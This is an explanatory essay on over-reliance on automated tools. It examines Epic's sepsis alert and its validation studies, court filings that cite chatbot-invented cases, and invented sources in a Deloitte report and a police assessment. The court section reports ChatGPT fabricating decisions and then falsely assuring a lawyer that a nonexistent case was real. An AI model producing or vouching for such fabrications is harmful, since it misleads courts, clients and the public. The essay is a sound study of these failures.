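Each x is a fact from the patient's record, such as age, heart rate, a laboratory result or a medicine. Epic estimated the constant a and the weights b from about 405,000 past patient encounters. The software recalculated the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerted staff when it reached a threshold that the hospital chose. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. If a score of 6 meant a 6% chance of sepsis, a hospital that set its threshold at 6 would accept many false alarms.

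*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the tool flags. A *false alarm* is an alert for a patient who does not develop sepsis. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but lowers sensitivity, so researchers often use a measure that covers every threshold, the *area under the curve* (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 2, 3 and 6. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

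### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan's academic medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and earlier studies with its customers.

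At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. In every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44. It also flagged 159 patients who did not have sepsis, so only about one in eight flagged patients had it.

Many of the correct alerts would not have helped either, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time. That is about 5 in every 1,000 hospitalizations, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

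### How it spread

The alert came as part of Epic's records software, so a hospital that already used Epic did not need another supplier. Federal agencies judge hospitals on sepsis, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* points out, and buying an early warning system lets a hospital show that it is doing something about the problem. An AUC of up to 0.83 appealed to such buyers, and its two decimal places made it look like a settled measurement.

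Wong, Otles and colleagues complained that companies were selling models using confidential performance documents that no independent expert had reviewed. Epic disputed the charge of secrecy, telling Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the full formula, its inputs and information about its accuracy (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). This answers the complaint only for customers, and it makes the hospitals' position harder to defend. If they could inspect the model, they could have tested it on their own patients. American supervisors already expected banks to test models bought from vendors in this way.

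The definition of sepsis used to produce the figures should have prompted such a test. Epic had identified cases in its development data from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that this trained the model to predict the cases clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

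An earlier study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), tested the model on 8,206 hospitalizations at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. One of the researchers worked for Epic. The score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The study might still have reassured a buyer, because the AUC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score, and the researchers noted that the model did not run in emergency departments, which may have explained some of the delay.

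### Reading the doctors' orders

The delay in Colorado suggested that the model might be detecting signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at 2 p.m. and order antibiotics. The model uses medicines as an input, so its score rises at 2.15 and triggers an alert. At 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares only the times of the alert and the formal criteria will credit the model with a correct prediction 45 minutes ahead, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert.

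*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores recorded after staff had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

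The model flagged one in five sepsis cases before any of those orders, and 5% of its alerts were correct. Since 4.9% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, staff picking patients at random would have been right about as often.

Part of the fall occurred because less information is available early in a stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders from clinicians. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which fits the suspicion that it depended on the orders, but most of the drop would probably have occurred without that dependence. An antibiotic order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, because doctors prescribe antibiotics for many infections that never lead to sepsis.

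### Epic's defence of the first version

In 2021 Epic said that the Michigan threshold was too low for ordinary ward staff and better suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It told Jercich (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) that each hospital has to find its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. Every alert requires that balance, but the choice of threshold does not explain the poor result. Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases, while the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

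Epic had a better argument in the 183 patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check a flagged patient, checking all 6,971 would take about 1,160 hours, or a little over six hours for each of the 183. That is a modest amount of time to spend to treat a septic patient sooner. But the calculation assumes that each patient triggers only one alert, and that nurses check every flagged patient equally carefully even though only about one in 38 is among the 183.

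Other studies of the first version were more favourable. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and others that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study relied on billing codes, and that staff who look harder for sepsis will find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no additional patient survives. According to Kamran and colleagues, however, a study by Burgin and others found that the model did not speed up antibiotic treatment.

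### The second version

Epic trained the second version of its model on patients classified under Sepsis-3, an international definition published in 2016. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, which is a fair defence of the original choice. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The model now combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

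*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems, including Michigan, over 227,091 patient encounters. The new version was better at every site and every threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

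False alarms remain common, and their number varies widely between hospitals. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the new version would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, 25 of whom would have sepsis. At MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland with less sepsis, it would flag about 50, of whom 11 would have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

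The new version also has a stated limit, which is that its scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. On Epic's advice, the researchers disregarded those scores, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If these cases are counted as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%, although no tool has much chance of warning of sepsis that is present within an hour of arrival.

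The model still depends partly on doctors' judgement under the new definition. Under Sepsis-3, researchers identify a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated does not count as a case. The results also depend on the definition. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and found 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3, compared with 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94 under the definition that the government uses to judge hospitals.

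They found little or no drop in performance before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. But under Sepsis-3, the AUC before the first lactate order fell to 0.75. This fall is hard to interpret because a separate measure of precision rose at the same time, so the mix of patients had probably changed too.

These AUCs mostly come from each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or over the whole stay if it never did. Ward staff, however, have to judge one alert at a time. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both approaches to 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine near Boston. Judged by highest scores, the new version had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each true one. When the researchers instead checked, hour by hour, whether patients with high recent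 scores developed sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

Tufts used the general version of the model, without training it on local patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues also assessed how well individual scores predicted sepsis over the next 12 hours, and their locally trained models had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85. The lower figure at Tufts may therefore reflect the lack of local training, the different method of calculation, or both.

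The studies also give hospitals reasons both for and against muting repeated alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, which then mutes the later, correct alert. None of these three studies measured whether the new version saves lives.

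### The buyer and the bedside

*Alert fatigue* is the medical term for disuse caused by too many false or unnecessary alerts, as with the invented lender's fraud alert. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The epidemic had changed the mix of patients, which may have made the model less accurate, but even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overwhelmed.

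STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* described the first version as a flop that sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off. The evidence that staff ignored it is mostly complaints and press reports rather than counts of dismissed alerts. The claim is still plausible, because similar things have happened with other tools. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, a study of a different alert, describes an earlier rollout at the institution where that study took place, in which false positives led clinicians to disengage.

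The people who relied too much on the alert were therefore mainly those who bought it. Hospital managers accepted a developer's accuracy figure as a guide to their own wards, often without testing it, while the staff who received the alerts learned from experience how seldom they helped. A nurse could check an alert against the patient within minutes, but members of a purchasing committee had no such quick feedback and did not have to answer the alerts. In some trials, however, doctors have followed wrong advice from a chatbot, so they do not resist every tool as they did this one.

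The staff's scepticism limited the harm from false alarms, such as unnecessary antibiotics, but also led them to disregard some useful warnings. Management may still count the alert among the hospital's safeguards when hardly anyone responds to it.

A hospital can test how well a model works on its own patients before staff see any alerts. Mass General Brigham trained the new version of Epic's sepsis model on its own records, then ran it for over five months in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model would have caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all patient encounters, and about one flag in nine would have been right. In August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released the new version, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

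## Fabricated citations in courts, 2023 to 2026

Lawyers in several countries have filed documents citing cases that chatbots made up, although they could have quickly checked whether the cases existed. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which a federal judge penalised two lawyers and their firm in June 2023. Courts and professional bodies then publicised the danger, so later filings of this kind are harder to explain by ignorance of it.

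### Where a nonexistent case comes from

The language model behind a chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a vast quantity of text. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, the English judge Sharp (2025) points out that false citations therefore result from how these tools are designed to work. A search engine returns nothing if no document matches the request, but a language model working without a case database does not check whether a matching case exists. When asked for an American appeal decision, it will probably produce two parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviation "F.3d", a page number, a court and a year, because such references usually follow that pattern.

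A language model is likely to cite a famous case correctly, because the same names and numbers occur together in many documents. For an obscure case, or one that doesn't exist, each part of the citation can be plausible while the combination is false. In *Mata*, ChatGPT produced a decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from the federal appeals court in Atlanta. Its volume and page number led to a different case, and its docket number belonged to another. Two of the three judges it named sat on that court, and the third sat on a different appeals court.

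The format of a case citation reassures lawyers partly because it shows them where to look, so the case seems checkable even if nobody checks it. A quick check can also mislead. One of the invented cases in *Ayinde* had a real reference number, but it belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates, while the claim in *Ayinde* was about housing.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. The airline, Avianca, asked the court to dismiss his claim because he had sued after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that time limit. The judge reconstructed what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

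Schwartz had been a litigator for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family but had never used it, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to "argue that" bankruptcy paused the time limit. Later he typed "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". In the research requests that Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether the argument was correct. The answers therefore supported his client, and they looked like real decisions.

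The chatbot gave him summaries and excerpts but no full decisions. He found two of its cases in his firm's research service, which may have encouraged him to trust the others. He also searched for *Varghese* and could not find it, though his testimony doesn't make clear whether he did this before the first filing. He told the court he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, which was easy to believe because his firm's database was limited. This is a clear example of automation bias, because he explained away evidence against the chatbot's answer.

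Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked its style and grammar but had not read any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed the work was reliable. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find seven of the decisions. LoDuca passed their document to Schwartz without reading it, and neither withdrew the brief.

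In April Castel ordered the lawyers to supply copies of the decisions, and they sent him excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Anyone who read the excerpts carefully should have been alarmed. *Varghese* began as a claim over one man's death and became another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. A second decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and received the reply that it existed and was available in two leading legal databases. The check was circular because the same program had made up the case. In May Schwartz presented these answers as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him. In June he said that he had asked only after Judge Castel raised the possibility of sanctions, and that the answers had confirmed his suspicions. Castel found the accounts contradictory.

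On 22 June Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. He based his finding of bad faith on their misleading statements and on their conduct once they had reason to doubt the cases. He wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. Schwartz's shallow understanding of the tool can explain the brief he wrote in March, but not the copies he supplied in April, when he knew that neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find the cases.

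### Warnings that were not enough

The software developer Willison (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he had naively expected the publicity about *Mata* to "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Lawyers in England had plenty of warnings. The barristers' regulator described *Mata* in a blog post in October 2023, and the solicitors' regulator warned about plausible but incorrect output a month later. The judiciary published guidance in December 2023, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, did the same in January 2024.

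In June 2025 Sharp and a second judge ruled on two English cases together. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim about temporary housing for a homeless man. She had also written that the law required the council to house him during a review, when the law only allowed this. After the council's solicitor reported that the cases did not exist, the trainee drafted a reply that referred to "cosmetic errors". Another judge ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

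Nobody has established that she used AI. She denied it, but later said that she might have taken account of AI-written summaries in her search results without realising what they were. The court concluded that either she had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used a generative AI tool and her denial was untrue. It decided that the evidence was strong enough to justify proceedings for contempt of court, but did not start them, partly because she was very junior and questions about her supervision remained unanswered.

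She told the court she knew AI was not a reliable source. If she did use it, she ignored a limit she already understood, and more guidance on chatbots would not have helped. Sharp concluded that publishing guidance was not enough, and wanted the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. She warned that courts would ask whether they had done so.

Judges were still dealing with fabricated citations in 2026. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course about using AI in legal practice. A course may help a lawyer who has misunderstood the tool, but it will help less if the lawyer knows the risk and is short of time.

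### Relying on someone else's check

In the second English case, a solicitor filed citations invented by a chatbot, though he had not used one himself. His client, Hamad Al-Haroun, was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. Al-Haroun researched the law with public AI tools, legal search engines and other websites, and the solicitor used the results without checking them. The court received 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument.

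One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge handling the application. Sharp and her colleague accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, and observed that a deliberate attempt to deceive the judge with a decision she had supposedly written was bound to fail. They still referred him to his regulator, and called it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

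LoDuca and the law centre in *Ayinde* had somewhat better reasons for trusting other people's work. LoDuca relied on an experienced colleague, and the law centre relied on a barrister it had hired for her expertise. The centre did not usually check barristers' citations, and its staff told the court it had not occurred to them that a barrister would cite nonexistent cases. Training them to use chatbots safely would not have prevented the mistake, because they were not using one. The centre's chief executive has since told his staff to check every citation they receive.

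Judges' staff have made similar mistakes. On 30 June 2025 the New Jersey federal judge Julien Neals issued a faulty opinion in a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. Neals (2025) wrote to the courts' administrators that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. His chambers and the intern's law school both prohibited this, but he had communicated his own policy only orally. A lawyer for the company pointed out the errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion. His corrected opinion in August again let the lawsuit continue, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

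On 20 July 2025 the Mississippi federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate (2025) later told court administrators that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. The state's lawyers asked him to correct it, and he replaced it three days after issuing it. The committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that, between them, his order and one from another federal judge misquoted state law, named people unconnected to the case and attributed made-up quotations to defendants.

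Both judges said that drafts in their chambers normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that someone had published these drafts first. Their explanation is plausible, although the two letters contain an identical sentence about a draft that "should have never been docketed", so they are not fully independent evidence of what went wrong. Both courts had a procedure for catching false citations, but nothing prevented staff from publishing an order that had skipped it.

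Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft independently, and staff must print every cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final version. Printing is a simple way to catch fabricated cases, because the database does not contain them. It also lets the judge read the real text and check whether it supports the point.

### What the database counts

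The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains the most widely cited list of these incidents. It had 206 cases in July 2025, when he told NPR (2025) that very few had occurred before that April. A blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), reported 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026, which means Charlotin had added about four a day since July 2025. The latest count, from the blog of the software vendor Vaquill, was 2,184 cases in October 2026, 1,492 of them (68%) in the United States.

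Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if a court or tribunal explicitly found, or implied, that a party had relied on false material from generative AI. Most of this material is fake citations, but he also counts other AI-generated arguments. An opponent's accusation is not enough by itself, though he makes some exceptions where a court discussed suspected AI use without confirming it. He does not try to list every false citation or every use of AI in court.

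The count cannot show how often AI-assisted documents contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such documents lawyers and litigants file. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told senators that it did not systematically track such incidents nationally. If courts caught false citations in 1% of 10,000 AI-assisted documents one year and in 0.5% of 200,000 the next, the count would rise from 100 to 1,000 even though the rate had halved.

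Some of the increase may also come from opponents checking more carefully and from judges mentioning AI more often in their decisions. But the list leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found. He sells a citation checker, so he benefits from public concern about the problem, but anyone can download the list and look up the decisions.

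### Unread cases before AI

Careless citation is much older than chatbots. Lawyers have long copied references from colleagues and earlier briefs without reading the cases, and the law centre's habit of trusting its barristers had nothing to do with AI. Fake authorities are also older than chatbots. Sharp mentions an English barrister who went to prison for 12 months, and was disbarred in 2008, after deliberately causing another person to put a fake authority before a court.

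But that barrister had to intend to deceive. A lawyer who carelessly copied a reference from a colleague's brief would usually still cite a real case, even if it was irrelevant or out of date, while one who carelessly copies a chatbot's answer can cite several cases that don't exist. Lawyers were used to trusting well-formed references, and this habit became overreliance when they applied it to generated text.

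Another objection is that courts are unusually good at catching such errors, because each side has a reason to attack the other's arguments. The evidence partly supports this. Opposing lawyers found the fake cases in *Mata* within two weeks, and lawyers for the parties found the errors in both judges' orders. An opposing lawyer has the expertise and independence needed for effective challenge, and a strong motive, which JPMorgan's model reviewers lacked when they approved a lower risk figure.

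False citations often do not decide the result either. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right about the law, and the judge who imposed the $1,000 fine granted part of that lawyer's request. But in another English case, a former solicitor appealing against being struck off cited 25 nonexistent cases, and the judge threw out his appeal as an abuse of the court's process.

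Known cases also make the courts look better at catching false citations than they are, because a case becomes known only after someone catches the error. False citations are probably least likely to be caught when the opposing party has no lawyer. In a 2023 tax appeal, a woman without a lawyer submitted nine invented decisions that a friend had given her. When the tribunal questioned the decisions, she asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's cases were genuine. She had not known that the public could look up judgments online.

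Even when a check catches a false citation, the burden falls mostly on people who did not make the mistake. The New York judge Linda Kevins warned in January 2026 that false citations waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money, AFP reported. Errors in a judge's own order can do harm before anyone corrects them, because the order may take effect at once. Neals's faulty opinion remained on the record for about three weeks.

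### Tools that search real cases

Many legal research tools now use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the tool searches real cases for passages that seem relevant and a language model then writes an answer based on them. This should make citations to nonexistent cases rarer, but the model can still misstate a passage or cite a real case for a point it does not support.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind. It also gives *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as an example of the problem. The study's rates may be out of date because vendors have since updated their products. The rates also don't measure how many citations were invented, since a tool can be wrong while citing a genuine case.

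A lawyer has better grounds for trusting a legal publisher's tool than Schwartz had for trusting ChatGPT. Sharp's judgment lists the databases of reputable legal publishers among the authoritative sources for checking AI research. But a publisher may sell both a database of judgments and a program that writes answers from it, and a lawyer who rightly trusts the database can easily come to trust the program as much.

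Mistakes about real cases take longer to find than invented cases. In a British tax appeal in 2025, a man without a lawyer used AI to help write his arguments. The cases they cited were real, but none supported his points. Looking up the case names would not have revealed the problem, so someone had to read the cases. The tribunal suggested asking AI tools not to answer when unsure and to cite specific paragraphs that a reader could check. Sharp and her colleague doubted that asking a tool not to answer when unsure would materially reduce the risk, and wrote that the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source.

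Charlotin's list doesn't show whether newer models invent fewer cases, because the number of people using them has changed too. A lower error rate could also make lawyers less careful. Suppose a tool gets one citation in 100 wrong, and a lawyer files briefs with 20 citations each. If the errors are independent, about 18% of the briefs will contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). A lawyer who checks two citations at random in a brief with a single error will find it only one time in ten. After a year of spot checks that mostly find nothing, he may well stop checking.

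## Invented evidence in a consultancy report and a police assessment, 2025 and 2026

Courts catch many false citations because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for them. Consultancy reports and police assessments seldom face such opponents. Their readers are mostly clients, colleagues and partner agencies, who can reasonably assume that someone before them has checked the facts. In 2025, invented material got past several layers of readers at two unrelated institutions. The consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that cited nonexistent books. In England, West Midlands Police produced a document that recommended keeping a football club's supporters away from a match and mentioned an earlier match that never took place.

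### A report with missing sources

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024, for A$440,000, to review whether the Targeted Compliance Framework followed the law. The framework is the largely automated system that suspends or cancels unemployment benefits when recipients do not meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered a short statement of its conclusions on 18 June 2025 and a full report on 4 July. The department released the review on 14 August, the same day as its *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025).

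Eight days later a journalist asked about four of the sources. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had found multiple errors in the report. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) lists what the firm eventually deleted: a dozen references to two nonexistent works by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Rudge's university, and two references to a nonexistent work by a Swedish professor. Deloitte had also misspelled the name of the judge in Deanna Amato's case, which helped end Robodebt, and had attributed to the judge a quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judgment.

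The court's orders in that case have no paragraph 25 or 26. The reference number Deloitte gave for the orders belongs to an unrelated migration case, as the journalist pointed out in an enquiry that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. In the invented quotation, the judge says a decision-maker needs evidence before claiming a debt. That is close to what the court decided, so a reader who remembered the outcome had little reason to doubt the quotation.

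### A task meant to tidy the footnotes

In a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said that its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool called MyAssist shortly before issuing the documents. They asked for a shorter version of a finished summary of the *Amato* case, and for complete citations in the correct style based on their complete source list and draft citations. On this account, the false references came from a step meant only to improve the presentation.

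Some of Deloitte's corrections fit this explanation. The firm replaced a nonexistent article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney with a real one from the same volume of the same journal, so a tool could have garbled the title. It replaced one of the invented Crawford books with a chapter she had co-written, which the same publisher had published in the same year.

Other corrections fit that explanation less well. Six footnotes had cited six different page ranges of that Crawford book, and Deloitte changed all six to cite the same chapter, without page numbers. It replaced a nonexistent 2012 article by Carolyn Adams about social security with her 2014 article about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If the real source had been on the list that staff gave the tool, Deloitte could have restored it.

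Rudge noticed that the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more real ones. Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* quotes his conclusion that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source". This is an inference, but the Adams substitution supports it. Consultants may have written some claims from general knowledge and wanted citations afterwards.

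Two web addresses in the original footnotes also ended in a stray site name followed by "+2" or "+10". These endings resemble the source labels that ChatGPT adds to answers from a web search. They suggest that someone used ChatGPT to look up sources as well as format them, although searching for missing addresses could count as completing a citation.

With the department's consent, Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse the welfare system's computer code, and the corrected report discloses this in its new methodology section. Rudge called the disclosure a confession and took it as confirmation that AI had caused the false references. He was right that AI had caused them, but in its letter, Deloitte blamed other tools, which staff had used on the citations and the case summary. When Deloitte listed its changes to the report on 26 September, the only AI use it mentioned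 was the tool the department had approved.

### Clicking on the links

The staff who ran the tools had the first chance to catch the errors, because they had the source list and could have compared the result with it. Deloitte said that all of them had training in the limits of generative AI and in checking its output against the sources, so ignorance is a poor explanation. It also said that a review had corrected some errors and missed others. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

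The department also had a chance to catch the invented references. On 1 July one of its assistant directors sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues" in the draft. She had evidently tried the links in the footnotes, because she reported three that led to missing pages and several with a stray space in the address. The references to Crawford, Adams and Carney had no links, so checking links could not expose them. Her colleagues had until the end of 2 July to send their edits.

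After the press enquiry, department staff checked the references one by one and marked more than 40 entries in the full report for review. Many of the faults were trivial, such as a wrong year, but staff could not find the work or provision cited in about half of the marked entries. One missing work was an article supposedly by Peter Whiteford, the professor who had warned about Robodebt in 2017. A failed search does not prove that a work doesn't exist, but it is a good reason to ask whoever cited it for a copy.

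The search took more patience than expertise, so the department could have done it in July. It is understandable that it didn't, because a client who pays for an expert review does not expect to look up every footnote. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, wrote to Deloitte that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". But in a notice at the front of the corrected report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte says it has "not attempted to verify these sources independently" unless it states otherwise.

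Deloitte's first answers understated the errors. On 22 August it drafted a press statement claiming that the content of each article was accurate and that "a few titles did not fully match". The same evening it assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation, and Deloitte eventually had to correct its summary of the *Amato* case in the body of the report.

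In its September letter, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. Rishniw replied on 8 September that nobody had told her department about generative AI (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). She asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 (about 22% of the total), and the firm did. Deloitte later accepted that it had not initially admitted using AI, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). By December the partner responsible was leaving, and the Department of Finance was asking other agencies about the quality of the firm's work.

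### Whether the findings stood

Deloitte said throughout that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. It first made this claim on the day of the enquiry, before it had finished checking the report. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a foundation.

Deloitte's main finding was that it could give no assurance that the system followed the law. It counted more than 370 rules in the system that staff had not consistently linked to any legislation, and it found no records of the human decisions that the law required. It also discussed three faults that the department itself had found, which had harmed at least 1,326 people. Most of the evidence for the main finding came from the department's own documents, interviews and the computer code, and none of these findings depends on a book by Crawford.

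Other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes a separate inquiry into the same system. According to Austaxpolicy, that inquiry found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled payments under one section of the law. In August 2026 the department was still reporting on its work to return the system to "lawful administration". Rudge hesitated to call the whole Deloitte report illegitimate, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence (*Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*).

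Missing sources weaken the recommendations more, because Deloitte used academic literature and foreign examples to decide what a better system would look like. One recommendation, for a system of separate modules, cited Carney's article. The academic who contacted the journalist said that Carney argued against the rigid conditions such a system might impose. Deloitte called this objection misguided, saying modules would leave more room for human judgement. Deloitte may be right about modules, but it would have to make that case without citing Carney.

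Correcting the footnotes also does not test the AI analysis of the code. Deloitte said staff had reviewed the output, but it said the same about the citations. The Ombudsman's findings make it unlikely that the code analysis led Deloitte to the wrong overall conclusion, though they cannot confirm every technical detail.

Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported new citation errors in the corrected version, and two academics doubted that their work, which it now cited, had much to do with welfare compliance. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026.

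### A match that never took place

Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 without the Israeli club's supporters, whom West Midlands Police had recommended banning. According to Radio Royal, the force's report to the city council's Safety Advisory Group referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never happened. The two clubs' past fixtures are public, so anyone who doubted the claim could have found the mistake in a few minutes.

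The invented match came from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, said so in a January 2026 letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, which The Jewish Chronicle quoted. Newspapers called the match a hallucination, the usual word for something a generative system makes up. Copilot can also draw on web pages, so it may have garbled a real one, but someone should have checked the match either way.

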